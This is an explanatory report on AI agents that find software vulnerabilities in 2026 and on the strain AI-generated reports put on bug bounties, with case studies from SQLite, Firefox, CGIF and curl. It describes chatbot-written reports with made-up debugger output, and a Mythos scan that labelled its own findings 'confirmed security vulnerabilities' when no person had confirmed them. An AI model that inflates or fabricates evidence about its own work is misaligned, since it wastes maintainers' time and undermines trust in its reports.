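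TYPO3, a system for managing websites, first announced that on 31 May it would stop paying rewards for flaws in extensions, the add-ons that other developers write (TYPO3, 2026). Later in the year it closed the whole bounty because the year's budget was gone and the volume of reports had become too much for its security team (TYPO3, 2026). Many of the reports described flaws of low to medium severity, and several people had reported the same flaws. False reports take up a project's time but earn no reward, so the exhausted budget suggests that many of these reports were valid. The usual argument about incentives leaves out that a bounty can also attract more valid reports than a project can afford.

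Google made the largest change, in two steps. In March, within days of the Linux Foundation grant it helped fund, it tightened the bounty rules for its own open source software, which includes the programming language Go. For some projects, a reporter now had to reproduce the flaw in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open source programs with huge numbers of generated inputs, or get a fix merged. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) opens by saying that Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions, but the rule it quotes only requires better proof.

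This wasn't enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the software itself. It will give an update in the first quarter of 2027. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It still accepts reports about its supply chain, such as a way to tamper with the code before users download it (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*), so Markovic's headline slightly overstates the freeze. Rewards in the programme had ranged from $100 to $31,337.

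By October 2026, reports to curl, which paid no bounties, were typically accurate, while reports to Google, which did pay, were mostly invalid, although senders had access to the same models. If better models alone explained curl's improvement, Google's reports should have improved too. This is some evidence, perhaps the best available, that bounties encourage false reports, but it depends on what Google counted as "not valid". Google published no counts and may have included real bugs that don't affect security. Most reports to curl also turn out not to be vulnerabilities. In the week to 11 April, the project received seven reports and confirmed one.

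### Fees, reputation and proof

A project that wants to keep its bounty can discourage bad reports most directly by charging a fee for each report. In the earlier example, suppose curl charged $20 per report and refunded it for a confirmed vulnerability. A sender with a 1% chance of confirmation could expect to gain about $11 and lose about $20, so the report would no longer be worth sending. A careful researcher with a 15% chance could expect to gain about $170 and lose $17, and would still send it. On paper, a fee is better than ending the bounty because careful researchers still get paid.

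Stenberg has at least twice rejected the idea of charging people a refundable fee to submit reports. In July 2025 he accepted that a fee would probably slow the senders down a lot, but he found it rather hostile for an open project. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money. When he ended the bounty, he added that charging people in many countries is complicated, and that someone would have to handle refunds and disputed card payments. He thought dropping the reward was simpler.

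These are mostly practical objections, and a platform such as HackerOne could deal with some of them for all its projects at once. The objection about openness is harder to answer. A fifth of the reports to curl by April 2025 described ordinary bugs, which the project wants to know about, and their senders would have lost their $20 unless the refund covered them too. The amounts also matter. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 and paying $20 for each accepted report. At those rates a sender needs better than even odds to make a profit, but even in curl's good years only about one report in six was accepted on average. A fee also makes little sense without a reward, since people would be paying to help a project.

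Reputation scores try to penalize rejected reports without charging reporters a fee. Reporters can evade them by opening new accounts, as they did with curl's bans. A good score can also mislead, since the person who reported an imaginary WebSocket flaw to curl in 2023 had a decent one. Stenberg still expects projects to need some kind of reputation system. In February 2026 he suggested that projects pool what they know about reporters and set conditions such as a minimum account age or a limit on how many reports one person can send. Such rules would slow down someone sending a hundred chatbot reports from a new account, but they would also delay a first-time reporter with a real flaw. That delay would do less harm than refusing the report.

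The third option is to demand proof, which makes a report more work to prepare. Google's bounty for the Chrome browser now favours short reports that contain little more than a reproducer. CyberScoop reported in May that GitHub, another funder of the March grant, had tightened its bounty's definition of a complete report after receiving many reports that lacked a working demonstration or described unrealistic attacks. Nextcloud asks reporters to check their findings by hand and send screenshots, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. Screenshots are weak proof because they can be faked, as the debugger session in the HTTP/3 report to curl was.

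*Copilot or Culprit?* offers some support for asking reporters for reproducers. Across its 101 projects, the odds that maintainers would confirm a bug were 2.25 times as high when the reporter had used AI to help reproduce it. Using AI to write the report made no such difference. But maintainers rejected 24% of AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5% of the others. The study covers bugs of all kinds, and people who reproduce bugs may be more careful in general, so requiring reproducers might help less than these odds suggest.

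A reproducer saves the most time when a machine can run it before a maintainer looks at the report, as with OSS-Fuzz. This works for crashes but much less well for flaws such as a missing permission check, because the program runs normally and a person has to decide whether it should have refused the request. As AI agents get better at building reproducers, the requirement to supply one will take less effort to meet and deter fewer senders, though more of the reports that meet it should be true.

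## How autonomous tools search for flaws and check them

The tools from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are AI agents, which are language models connected to other software. They choose which parts of a codebase to examine, test possible flaws and write up the results without step-by-step human direction. They usually try to build a working reproducer before anyone reports a flaw. Fuzzing and static analysis, two older kinds of automatic testing, had already removed many of the easier bugs from popular projects.

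### What fuzzing and static analysis miss

A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures. It needs a harness, which *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) describes as the glue code between the fuzzer and the project. Someone has to write the harness and update it as the project changes.

Most fuzzers use coverage, a record of which parts of the code have run, to guide their search. If an input makes the program jump between two blocks of code in a new way, the fuzzer keeps that input and tries variations on it. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains how flaws escape this process. GStreamer, a multimedia framework for Linux desktops, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. GStreamer's two active fuzzers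 reached only about 19% of the code.

Flaws can also survive in code that the fuzzer does reach. In GitHub's example, a web server divides by zero if a request has exactly 4,312 bytes of padding. The fuzzer ran the faulty function 1,910 times without trying that number. Every line had already run, so coverage could not guide the fuzzer toward other amounts of padding. Fuzzers also tend to stop each run after a few milliseconds and limit the size of the input, so they miss flaws that need more time or larger inputs.

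Code scanners use static analysis, which needs no harness and can cover parts of a program that no test reaches. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* attributes the scanners' many false positives to simple pattern matching, though Google is selling a competing product. Static analysis also misses some real flaws. In Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), Chrome's security team describes code that is safe until someone makes a small, unrelated change elsewhere.

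An AI agent uses parts of both methods. It reads code without being limited to fixed rules and runs the program on a few inputs chosen to test a particular suspicion. Google's Project Zero, a team of vulnerability researchers, began work on such a system, Naptime, in mid-2023. The aim was to copy the "iterative, hypothesis-driven approach" of human experts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI*.

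### How Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite

Naptime became Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. Google Project Zero (2024) described in detail how Big Sleep found its first flaw in widely used software, which was in SQLite.

Developers who fix one mistake often leave similar ones elsewhere, so the team had the agent look for those, a method called variant analysis. It suited the models of 2024 better than an open-ended search because it gave them a definite place to start. The team collected recent changes to SQLite, removed the trivial ones, then gave the agent the description and code of a change and asked it to look for related problems that the developers might not have fixed.

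The successful run used the model Gemini 1.5 Pro and went roughly like this:

1. The change affected how SQLite handles search conditions on "virtual tables", whose contents come from a piece of code instead of stored data. The agent suggested that SQLite might handle some conditions wrongly, and named two functions to examine.
2. It adapted a test that came with the change and ran it in a debugger. The test failed because it needed an extension that this copy of SQLite didn't have.
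3. The agent searched the source code for a virtual table that it could use, chose one that generates a series of numbers, and wrote a new query.
4. SQLite crashed, but in a different function from the two that the agent had named.
5. The agent worked out the cause from the crash, wrote a short query that triggered it reliably, and produced a report.

SQLite normally numbers columns from zero but uses −1 for a row's built-in identifier. The faulty function didn't handle −1, so it could write to memory just before the start of a short list. The agent's copy of SQLite included debug assertions, which stop the program when a programmer's assumption is false. One of these checks, which ordinary releases leave out, caught the mistake. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release.

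The agent's first theory was vague and pointed to the wrong place. A chatbot that stopped there might have confidently reported a flaw in a function that had none. The agent found the real flaw by running the program.

Fuzzers had missed this flaw partly because the OSS-Fuzz harness did not include the number-series table, and another harness contained an older version of the function without the bug. Project Zero then fuzzed the same program it had given the agent and found nothing in 150 hours of processor time. That comparison is a little unfair to fuzzing, because the fuzzer was general-purpose and most random changes make a database query invalid. The team thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep, but that judgement was about a 2024 model, and the later systems are much stronger.

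In 2025 Google also had Big Sleep work from evidence about attackers as well as source code. Google Cloud reported that its threat intelligence group and the agent had together identified a critical SQLite flaw that attackers knew about and were about to use.

By July 2026 Big Sleep and CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that repairs code, were running every 24 hours on all changes to Chrome's code. The Chrome team had also built an agent to search the existing code. This agent can consult Chrome's past CVEs and full change history. A second "critic" agent checks its findings against developers' notes on which data each component should trust. The team repeats the searches because a model can give different results on the same code. It also still uses fuzzers, which it finds especially good at catching bugs that arise when distant parts of the browser interact.

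### Anthropic's approach with Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave its model much less direction. In February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described putting Claude Opus 4.6 in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the latest code of various open source projects, along with ordinary utilities, debuggers and fuzzers. They gave the model no special instructions for using these tools and no custom software for finding vulnerabilities, because they wanted to test what a general-purpose model could do.

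Claude used variant analysis to find a flaw in Ghostscript, which processes PostScript and PDF files. It first tried fuzzing and then reading the code, but neither produced anything significant. It then found an earlier security fix in the project's history. It looked for other places that called the same function, found one that the fix had missed, and built a file that crashed the program.

In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, Claude looked for functions that programmers often misuse. It found several uses of `strcat`, which joins pieces of text without checking whether the result fits. An ordinary scanner could have flagged those lines, but Claude also worked out that the text could overflow the available memory. Existing fuzzers had rarely reached that code because an input must meet many conditions to do so. Anthropic chose these examples to show what language models add to other tools,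 so they are a poor guide to how often searches fail.

By April the company was searching more systematically. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a container, an isolated environment without internet access, that holds the program and its source code. Claude first ranks the project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that interprets data from the internet might get a 5. Many copies of the agent then work in parallel, starting with the highest-ranked files. Each copy takes a different file, which makes them less likely to find the same bug hundreds of times.

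Each copy receives a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asks it to find a vulnerability. The prompt presupposes a flaw, much like the ones that senders of hallucinated reports gave their chatbots. But here the agent can run the program to test its ideas, and it can finish by reporting that it found no bug. If it finds one, it writes a report with a reproducer. About a thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

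Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a more elaborate set of tools that the company began offering qualified customers in May. These tools map a codebase, identify likely targets, start several agents and sort their findings. A separate product, Claude Security, entered public beta for business customers. Anthropic went on to build specialised software even though the February experiment had shown that Claude could find flaws without it. Another Anthropic tool, the OSS Scanner, found September's serious curl flaw.

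### The CGIF flaw

The third example from February, in a library for writing GIF images called CGIF, shows why running every line of a program may not reveal a flaw. GIF files use LZW compression, which builds a dictionary of pixel sequences as it goes through an image. When a sequence comes up again, the encoder can write one short code for all of it.

When the dictionary reaches its fixed maximum size, the encoder writes a "clear" code, which marks where the program reading the image should start a new dictionary. Clear codes take up space without describing any pixels. In most images, repetition saves far more space than these codes use, but if there is too little repetition, the compressed data can be larger than the original.

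CGIF was written on the assumption that this would never happen, so in the rare cases when it did, CGIF set aside too little memory, which could cause a buffer overflow. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

A compression method that preserves all the data can avoid making any file longer only if it never makes any file shorter. There are 2ⁿ possible files of *n* bits, but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, counting the empty file. Each file needs a different output so that it can be recovered, so if some files become shorter, others must become longer.

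Anthropic's *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* (2026), an entry in its public record of findings, explains an error of this kind. For an image with *n* pixels, CGIF allowed for at most *n* + 2 codes: one for each pixel, a clear code at the start and an end code. But if the encoder resets its dictionary *r* times, it may need as many as *n* + 2 + *r* codes.

Line coverage measures how many of a program's lines the tests run. Branch coverage measures whether they take each decision both ways, for example with the dictionary full and not full. A large image could fill the dictionary and make CGIF write a clear code, but still contain enough repetition for the compressed output to fit in its buffer. Tests like this could cover every line and branch without causing an overflow, because the overflow depends on the total size of the output. A fuzzer guided by coverage would also be unlikely to favor an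 image that came closer to overflowing the buffer, since that image would run the same code.

Claude could instead compare the amount of memory the code set aside with what it had learned about LZW in training. It then built an input that triggered the overflow, which surprised the researchers more than the discovery itself. Project Zero tried to find the SQLite flaw with a fuzzer, but Carlini and colleagues do not report trying this for the LZW flaw. Their example shows that full coverage cannot rule out such a flaw, but a well-designed fuzzer might still have found it. GitHub suggests that flaws like this may also survive because researchers fuzz the code that reads media files much more than the code that writes them.

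### OpenAI's threat models

Aardvark, which OpenAI introduced as a private beta in 2025, works in four stages, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. The agent, which then used GPT-5, first reads the whole codebase to work out what the program needs to protect, and writes a threat model. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), this is a plain-language description of how the program works and where it may be vulnerable, such as the parts that let users upload data.

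In the second stage, Aardvark compares each new change with the threat model and the rest of the code. When someone first connects a project, Aardvark also searches the project's history for older flaws. In the third stage, it tries to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Finally, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes a patch, which Aardvark scans before passing it to a person for review.

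OpenAI says that the tool reads code and writes and runs tests rather than relying on fuzzing. In OpenAI's trials, it also found logic errors and incomplete fixes. The threat model is especially useful for finding logic errors, because the code alone may not show who should be allowed to do what. But the threat model can be wrong, and an agent that doesn't know a function is only for administrators might report an administrator's access to it as a vulnerability.

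In March 2026 OpenAI renamed the tool Codex Security and made it more widely available. Users can edit the threat model, and when they change the severity of a finding, the tool can use that correction in later scans. OpenAI reported that the false positive rate fell by more than half during the beta. It did not publish the starting rate, so the reported drop doesn't show how many false positives remained.

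The June update described in OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) added a way to check findings from other scanners or bug bounty reports. The tool now also tries to determine whether an attacker can reach the affected code. OpenAI's *Codex Security* was still a research preview in late October, according to its help page.

The same page defines validation as an attempt to reproduce a flaw before showing it to the user, but the tool can't always reproduce one. In its March announcement, OpenAI promised sandbox tests only "where possible". OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* describes checking a fix by adding a test that fails before the patch and passes afterwards. If the tool can't safely make a reliable test, it records a "proof gap". An engineer then has to decide with less evidence, but knows what is missing.

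### CodeMender and the cause behind a crash

Google DeepMind designed CodeMender mainly to repair flaws. A crash shows where a program failed, which can be far from the mistake that caused it. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a crash report that pointed to a buffer overflow, when the mistake was in how the program tracked nested elements while reading an XML file. A patch that only added a size check where the program crashed might have left that mistake in place.

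CodeMender uses a debugger, a code search tool and several kinds of program analysis, including fuzzing, to trace a crash back to its cause. It then writes a patch and checks whether the patch removes the cause, keeps the program working and follows the project's style. As one of these checks, a second language model compares the old and new code for unintended differences. If a check fails, the agent revises the patch. Human researchers see only the patches that pass. When Google announced the tool in October 2025, researchers were reviewing every one of these patches before submitting it to a project.

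CodeMender can also protect code in which nobody has found a flaw. Google used it on libwebp, an image library, to add annotations that make the compiler insert bounds checks. According to Popa and Flynn, these checks would have made most buffer overflows in the annotated code impossible to exploit, including one that attackers used against iPhones in 2023. Such changes could lead to fewer reports in the future, but maintainers still have to review the changes.

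In July 2026 Google turned CodeMender into a commercial product, available as a public preview. The main change, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, is that the agent now builds the customer's program and attacks it in a sandbox the customer controls, to test whether a suspected flaw is exploitable. It can search a whole codebase for flaws and repair known ones, but a developer must approve each patch before it goes into the code.

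### What a successful test proves

The false HTTP/3 report to curl included debugger output that a language model had made up. When one of these agents runs a debugger, the output comes from the program itself. This is the main difference between a validated finding and a chatbot's guess, since both can start from the same mistaken idea.

Memory errors are the easiest flaws to validate. Many cause a crash, and a sanitizer can catch those that do not. A sanitizer adds checks to a program and reports when the program accesses memory it shouldn't. Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory errors partly because they are easy to validate. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls any such reliable test a "task verifier" and says that Claude works best when it has one. With a verifier, Claude can see that an idea has failed and try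 another without waiting for a person.

In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that AddressSanitizer, a widely used sanitizer, separates real bugs from hallucinations "perfectly". All 112 bugs that Anthropic sent to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, turned out to be real. But a real bug isn't necessarily a vulnerability, and Ben Asher and colleagues counted only 22 vulnerabilities from the same project. A sanitizer shows that a bad memory access happened, but someone still has to work out whether an attacker could cause it. The report that defnull described, about an internal function that crashed, never showed that an attacker could cause the crash.

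Logic errors have no equivalent test. A program that lets one user read another user's files may run normally while doing so. An agent can show that it read a file, but this proves a flaw only if the program should have refused. The complaint about curl's `file://` addresses would pass a test that checked only whether the file was read, although curl was working as intended.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits began working with open source projects in June 2026. One of their methods, differential testing, gives the same input to two programs that implement the same protocol. If the programs behave differently, one of them may be wrong, but the test doesn't show which, and it misses any mistake they share. The teams also used Codex to turn projects' specifications into tests. These tests can catch a program that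 violates its specification, but many projects have never written down exactly who should be allowed to do what.

A second agent can also review the finding. Anthropic asks a new copy of the model whether a bug report is "real and interesting", mainly to remove bugs that would affect almost nobody. The Chrome team's critic agent has a similar job. A reviewer that starts fresh may catch mistakes in the first agent's argument, but two copies of one model can easily make the same wrong assumption about how people use a program, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a crash.

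OpenAI acknowledged in June that leading models still "produce a high volume of false positives" alongside real flaws. Trail of Bits engineers therefore reviewed every security issue by hand before sending it to a maintainer. They reproduced the evidence, checked it against the project's documentation, removed duplicates and reassessed the severity. OpenAI had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem, so its statement is good evidence that automatic validation was not yet enough.

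### Where people remain involved

These tools work autonomously between the prompt and the result, choosing what to read, writing their own tests and dropping ideas that fail. People still choose the project, prepare a copy that runs, decide what the tool may access and often choose the kind of flaw to look for. In the SQLite search, people also selected the code changes and switched on the assertions that exposed the bug.

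People usually review the findings before a report goes out. When Google announced Big Sleep's first 20 reported vulnerabilities in 2025, it said the agent had found and reproduced each one by itself, but a human expert had reviewed them before they were reported, according to TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*. Claude found Anthropic's first Firefox bug in twenty minutes, and three researchers then checked it. By the time they had submitted it, Claude had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

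Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk, without checking each crash first. This suited a large organisation with its own security staff. For most open source projects, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes the report. By May, though, Anthropic was also sending unchecked findings to maintainers who asked for them.

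On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) uses the term "candidate" for anything Claude flags that no one has triaged yet. VulnCheck quotes the company as calling independent human review the "rate limiting step". The review isn't perfect. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered its count of reported findings, largely because many turned out to duplicate its other findings.

Google has automated more of this work for Chrome. Its system filters incoming reports, tests their reproducers, suggests a severity and assigns each bug to a developer, so developers spend less time sorting reports by hand. Other agents write and compare possible fixes. Developers can correct the severity, and they review the fix before it goes into the browser. Google can arrange this because it controls both the tools and the code, whereas a company that reports a flaw to someone else's project cannot decide how the project's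 maintainers work.

The companies running these searches require human review before disclosure as a matter of policy. Anthropic said in April that it might eventually have to relax its requirement, and promised to announce any change. Other people can run similar searches and decide for themselves whether anyone checks the results before they are sent to a maintainer. For example, users with access to OpenAI's Codex Security can run its command-line version, whose local scans do not pause for approval.

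## What the tools found and what counts as a vulnerability

Shortly before the March grant, Anthropic reported that its model had found more than 500 flaws, and OpenAI published figures that add up to more than 11,000. The two companies were counting different things, so OpenAI's tool had not necessarily found twenty times as many vulnerabilities.

### From a finding to a serious vulnerability

A suspected flaw can pass through four steps:

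1. **Finding.** A tool flags something, and nobody has checked it.
2. **Bug.** Someone establishes that the code really misbehaves, for example by running a reproducer.
3. **Confirmed vulnerability.** The project's maintainers accept that the bug breaks a security guarantee.
4. **Serious vulnerability.** The maintainers rate it high or critical.

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which thousands of raw findings became 99 checked reports for six open source projects. The maintainers had not yet ruled on those reports.

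Developers also count CVEs and fixes, but neither count corresponds to a single step. Maintainers often fix bugs that aren't vulnerabilities, and sometimes fix vulnerabilities without requesting a CVE. The best-known totals from before the grant include nearly all of these kinds of counts.

| What the total counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity, in 1.2 million code changes | OpenAI |
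| Bugs checked by the developer or an outside researcher | More than 500, which Anthropic called high-severity | Carlini and colleagues |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 22 in Firefox | Ben Asher and colleagues |
| Serious vulnerabilities | 14 of those 22, as rated by Mozilla | Ben Asher and colleagues |
| CVEs | 14, for reports to open source projects | OpenAI |
| Fixes accepted by projects | 72 | Popa and Flynn |

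OpenAI's 792 critical findings came from 30 days of scanning code from users of the Codex Security beta, while its 14 CVEs came from its own work on open source projects. Dividing the CVEs by the findings therefore does not give a success rate. OpenAI did not report how many of the findings those users accepted. The tool assigned the severity ratings itself. OpenAI said that the rate of findings with exaggerated severity had fallen by more than 90% during the beta, which suggests that the early ratings were often too high.

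Anthropic's 500 findings have been through more checks. Claude reviewed the crashes it had found, merged duplicates and ranked what was left. A member of Anthropic's team or an outside researcher then validated each flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*. But the company had only begun to report them, so few maintainers could have confirmed any. Axios also noted that some flaws could crash a system and others could corrupt memory. A maintainer might well rate some of the crashes below "high".

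CodeMender produced the 72 fixes over six months. The total shows that maintainers considered the changes worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how many new flaws the agent found, because it is mainly a repair tool.

### Anthropic's later figures

Anthropic has since published a count for almost every stage of its work. On 2 November 2026, its dashboard listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real.

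By then Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects. The outside firms had checked 1,862 of these. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, and some of those may be false positives. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports and fixed 629 flaws.

A response may be a rejection, so none of these figures gives the number of confirmed vulnerabilities. The number of fixes is probably the closest, though it omits flaws that maintainers have accepted but not yet fixed. The dashboard's 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories are a poor measure because one flaw can have both, and a flaw in the remote desktop program FreeRDP appears under two CVE numbers.

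The 94.2% figure includes real bugs that someone had already reported, and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because an attacker can't normally reach the code or because the project doesn't promise to protect against that kind of attack. Anthropic says it has to rely on the outside firms' assessments because it learns what maintainers think only after reporting a flaw. The figure is a fair measure of how often Claude reports bugs that don't exist, but it overstates how often Claude finds vulnerabilities. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

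In May, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had rated 6,202 findings as high or critical. Reviewers, almost all from the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of them, judging 1,587 (91%) to be real and 1,094 (62%) to be high or critical. The maintainers might have rated even fewer of them as high or critical.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the May data "fishy" because maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. According to the security mailing list Openwall (2026), the dashboard at the time showed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%.

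Coordinated disclosure explains the secrecy, and many of the reports were recent. By November the share had doubled to 12%, which is still low. The dashboard also publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from its full text. When Anthropic later releases the text, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the company hasn't changed the text. Until then, outsiders can't judge whether a finding is a vulnerability.

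VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, did its own count in September and found that fewer than one in ten of the project's findings had reached a maintainer. It also found that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, while maintainers had fixed 202. A withdrawn finding isn't necessarily false, since it may be a duplicate.

### OpenAI's and Google's later figures

OpenAI's largest result was in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where its GPT-6 Cyber model helped an automated system identify 1,724 flaws, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). In tests, the system used 948 of them to gain administrator-level access. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, puts the cost of using the model at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploited flaw.

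A working attack is much better evidence of a vulnerability than a crash is, because it shows what an attacker would gain. These flaws all allow "local privilege escalation", in which someone who can already run programs on a machine takes control of it. They have passed a harder test than most of the bugs in Anthropic's totals, but the kernel's maintainers still have to assess them.

Those maintainers already knew about some of the flaws. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a third were already under public discussion. The word "patched" in that headline overstates the result, because OpenAI's system only generated patches, which don't help users until the kernel's developers accept them.

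OpenAI's programme with Trail of Bits counts "issues", a broader category than vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported hundreds of bugs from the first week's work on 19 projects. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, a later tally on the programme's website, counts 2,055 reported issues and 472 accepted patches across 72 codebases.

Google has published less about Big Sleep. In 2025 it reported a first total of 20 vulnerabilities, some of them in the image software ImageMagick and in FFmpeg, a video library whose developers later quarrelled with Google over who should fix such flaws. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* noted that the details were still confidential, so outsiders could not yet check the severity.

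Google's high counts of security fixes in 2026 are for its own browser, Chrome. Versions 149 and 150 contained 1,072 fixes, more than the previous 23 versions combined, and by July the year's total had passed 1,800, SecurityWeek reported. Google attributed the rise to an agent system that uses its Gemini models. One of the flaws it found had been in Chrome for 13 years and let an attacker escape the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer.

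Google maintains Chrome, so these fixes have a maintainer's approval, unlike most of the findings on Anthropic's dashboard. But the figures count every security fix in those versions, presumably including fixes for flaws that people outside Google reported, and they don't show how many of the flaws Big Sleep found.

### When the real discoveries began

The first real discoveries came before 2025, the year Google published Big Sleep's first 20 vulnerabilities and OpenAI launched Aardvark. Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite in 2024, and Google's *A summer of security* says the agent had found its first real-world vulnerability by November of that year.

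Google believed the SQLite discovery was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* reported that Google acknowledged other AI tools had already found different kinds of flaws. SQLite's developers accepted and fixed the flaw before it appeared in an official release, so someone who counts only flaws in released software could reasonably exclude it.

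Discoveries became more common in 2025, and some came from outside the large AI companies. The researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. Heelan stresses in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that the model had no tools or agent software. A person chose the code and gave it to the model, so the discovery was real but not autonomous.

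The security company AISLE used an AI system to examine the encryption library OpenSSL. AISLE was credited with 13 of the 14 CVEs assigned to OpenSSL in 2025, according to a company post quoted in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026). OpenSSL's team confirmed and published these flaws, which makes them better evidence than a larger number of unreviewed findings.

Two of the OpenSSL flaws also appear to be among OpenAI's examples for Codex Security, and OpenAI says two of its CVEs involved "dual reporting". Adding up the developers' totals would therefore count some flaws more than once.

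AI tools found flaws on a larger scale in 2026. Anthropic's total of 500 dates from February, and the four-figure totals for open source code and for Chrome all came later. The first real discoveries were already more than a year old for any maintainers who noticed a sudden change that spring.

### Firefox

The Firefox project shows all four steps most clearly, because Mozilla judged the results and let Anthropic publish them. Over two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 vulnerabilities, about a fifth of the reports. Fourteen of them were high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox in 2025.

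The other 90 reports described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities. Mozilla had asked for every crash, so these reports don't count much against the model.

Ben Asher and colleagues then tried to turn the reported flaws into attacks. They ran Claude several hundred times, which cost about $4,000, and it produced working attacks for two of the flaws. Both worked only in a test version of the browser without its sandbox and some other defences. Mozilla rated flaws without waiting for a working attack, as most projects would. A better attacker may succeed where the model failed, as OpenAI's kernel results eight months later suggest.

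Mozilla then tested Mythos Preview, and found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, about twelve times as many as Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148. Because the count is of vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in its own product, it doesn't rely on the model's assessment of its own findings.

### Three kinds of AI scan at curl

curl's experience with the same model was very different. Through Alpha-Omega, Anthropic offered access to Mythos to open source projects, and Stenberg accepted. After weeks of delay, someone who already had access ran the scan for the project instead. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, and the posts alongside it, describes the result, which arrived on 6 May 2026.

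The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg found the word "confirmed" a little amusing, because only the AI had confirmed the findings. After several hours' work, the curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives that pointed to shortcomings curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug.

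The model did much better on bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities. It listed about twenty, explained them well and made hardly any mistakes.

A month later, an engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl as part of the company's work with OpenAI, presumably with OpenAI's models. The review produced 22 issues. By 12 June the curl team had accepted one as a vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, June 12, 2026*). The rest were bugs, unclear passages in the documentation and a few false positives.

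Before either of these, the project had used AI tools from AISLE and ZeroPath as well as Codex Security. Over eight to ten months they led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, and Stenberg thought probably a dozen or more of the findings had become CVEs.

Vulnerabilities made up a similar share of the findings in each case. One in about 25 of the Mythos scan's findings was a vulnerability, counting its five claimed "vulnerabilities" and twenty other bugs together, compared with one in 22 for Trail of Bits and perhaps one in 20 for the earlier tools. These rough figures suggest that the Mythos scan looked worse mainly because it called five of its findings confirmed vulnerabilities, while Trail of Bits delivered a list of issues.

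Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools did. But in the same post he wrote that AI tools are far better at finding security flaws than traditional code analysers, and that any project that hasn't used them will probably find a huge number of problems when it does.

The usual reply is that curl is unusually well tested, so even an excellent tool would find little there. The Mythos report itself called curl one of the most fuzzed and audited C codebases. Stenberg partly agrees, because earlier AI tools had already removed many of the easier bugs, and he acknowledged that Mythos might do better on other projects.

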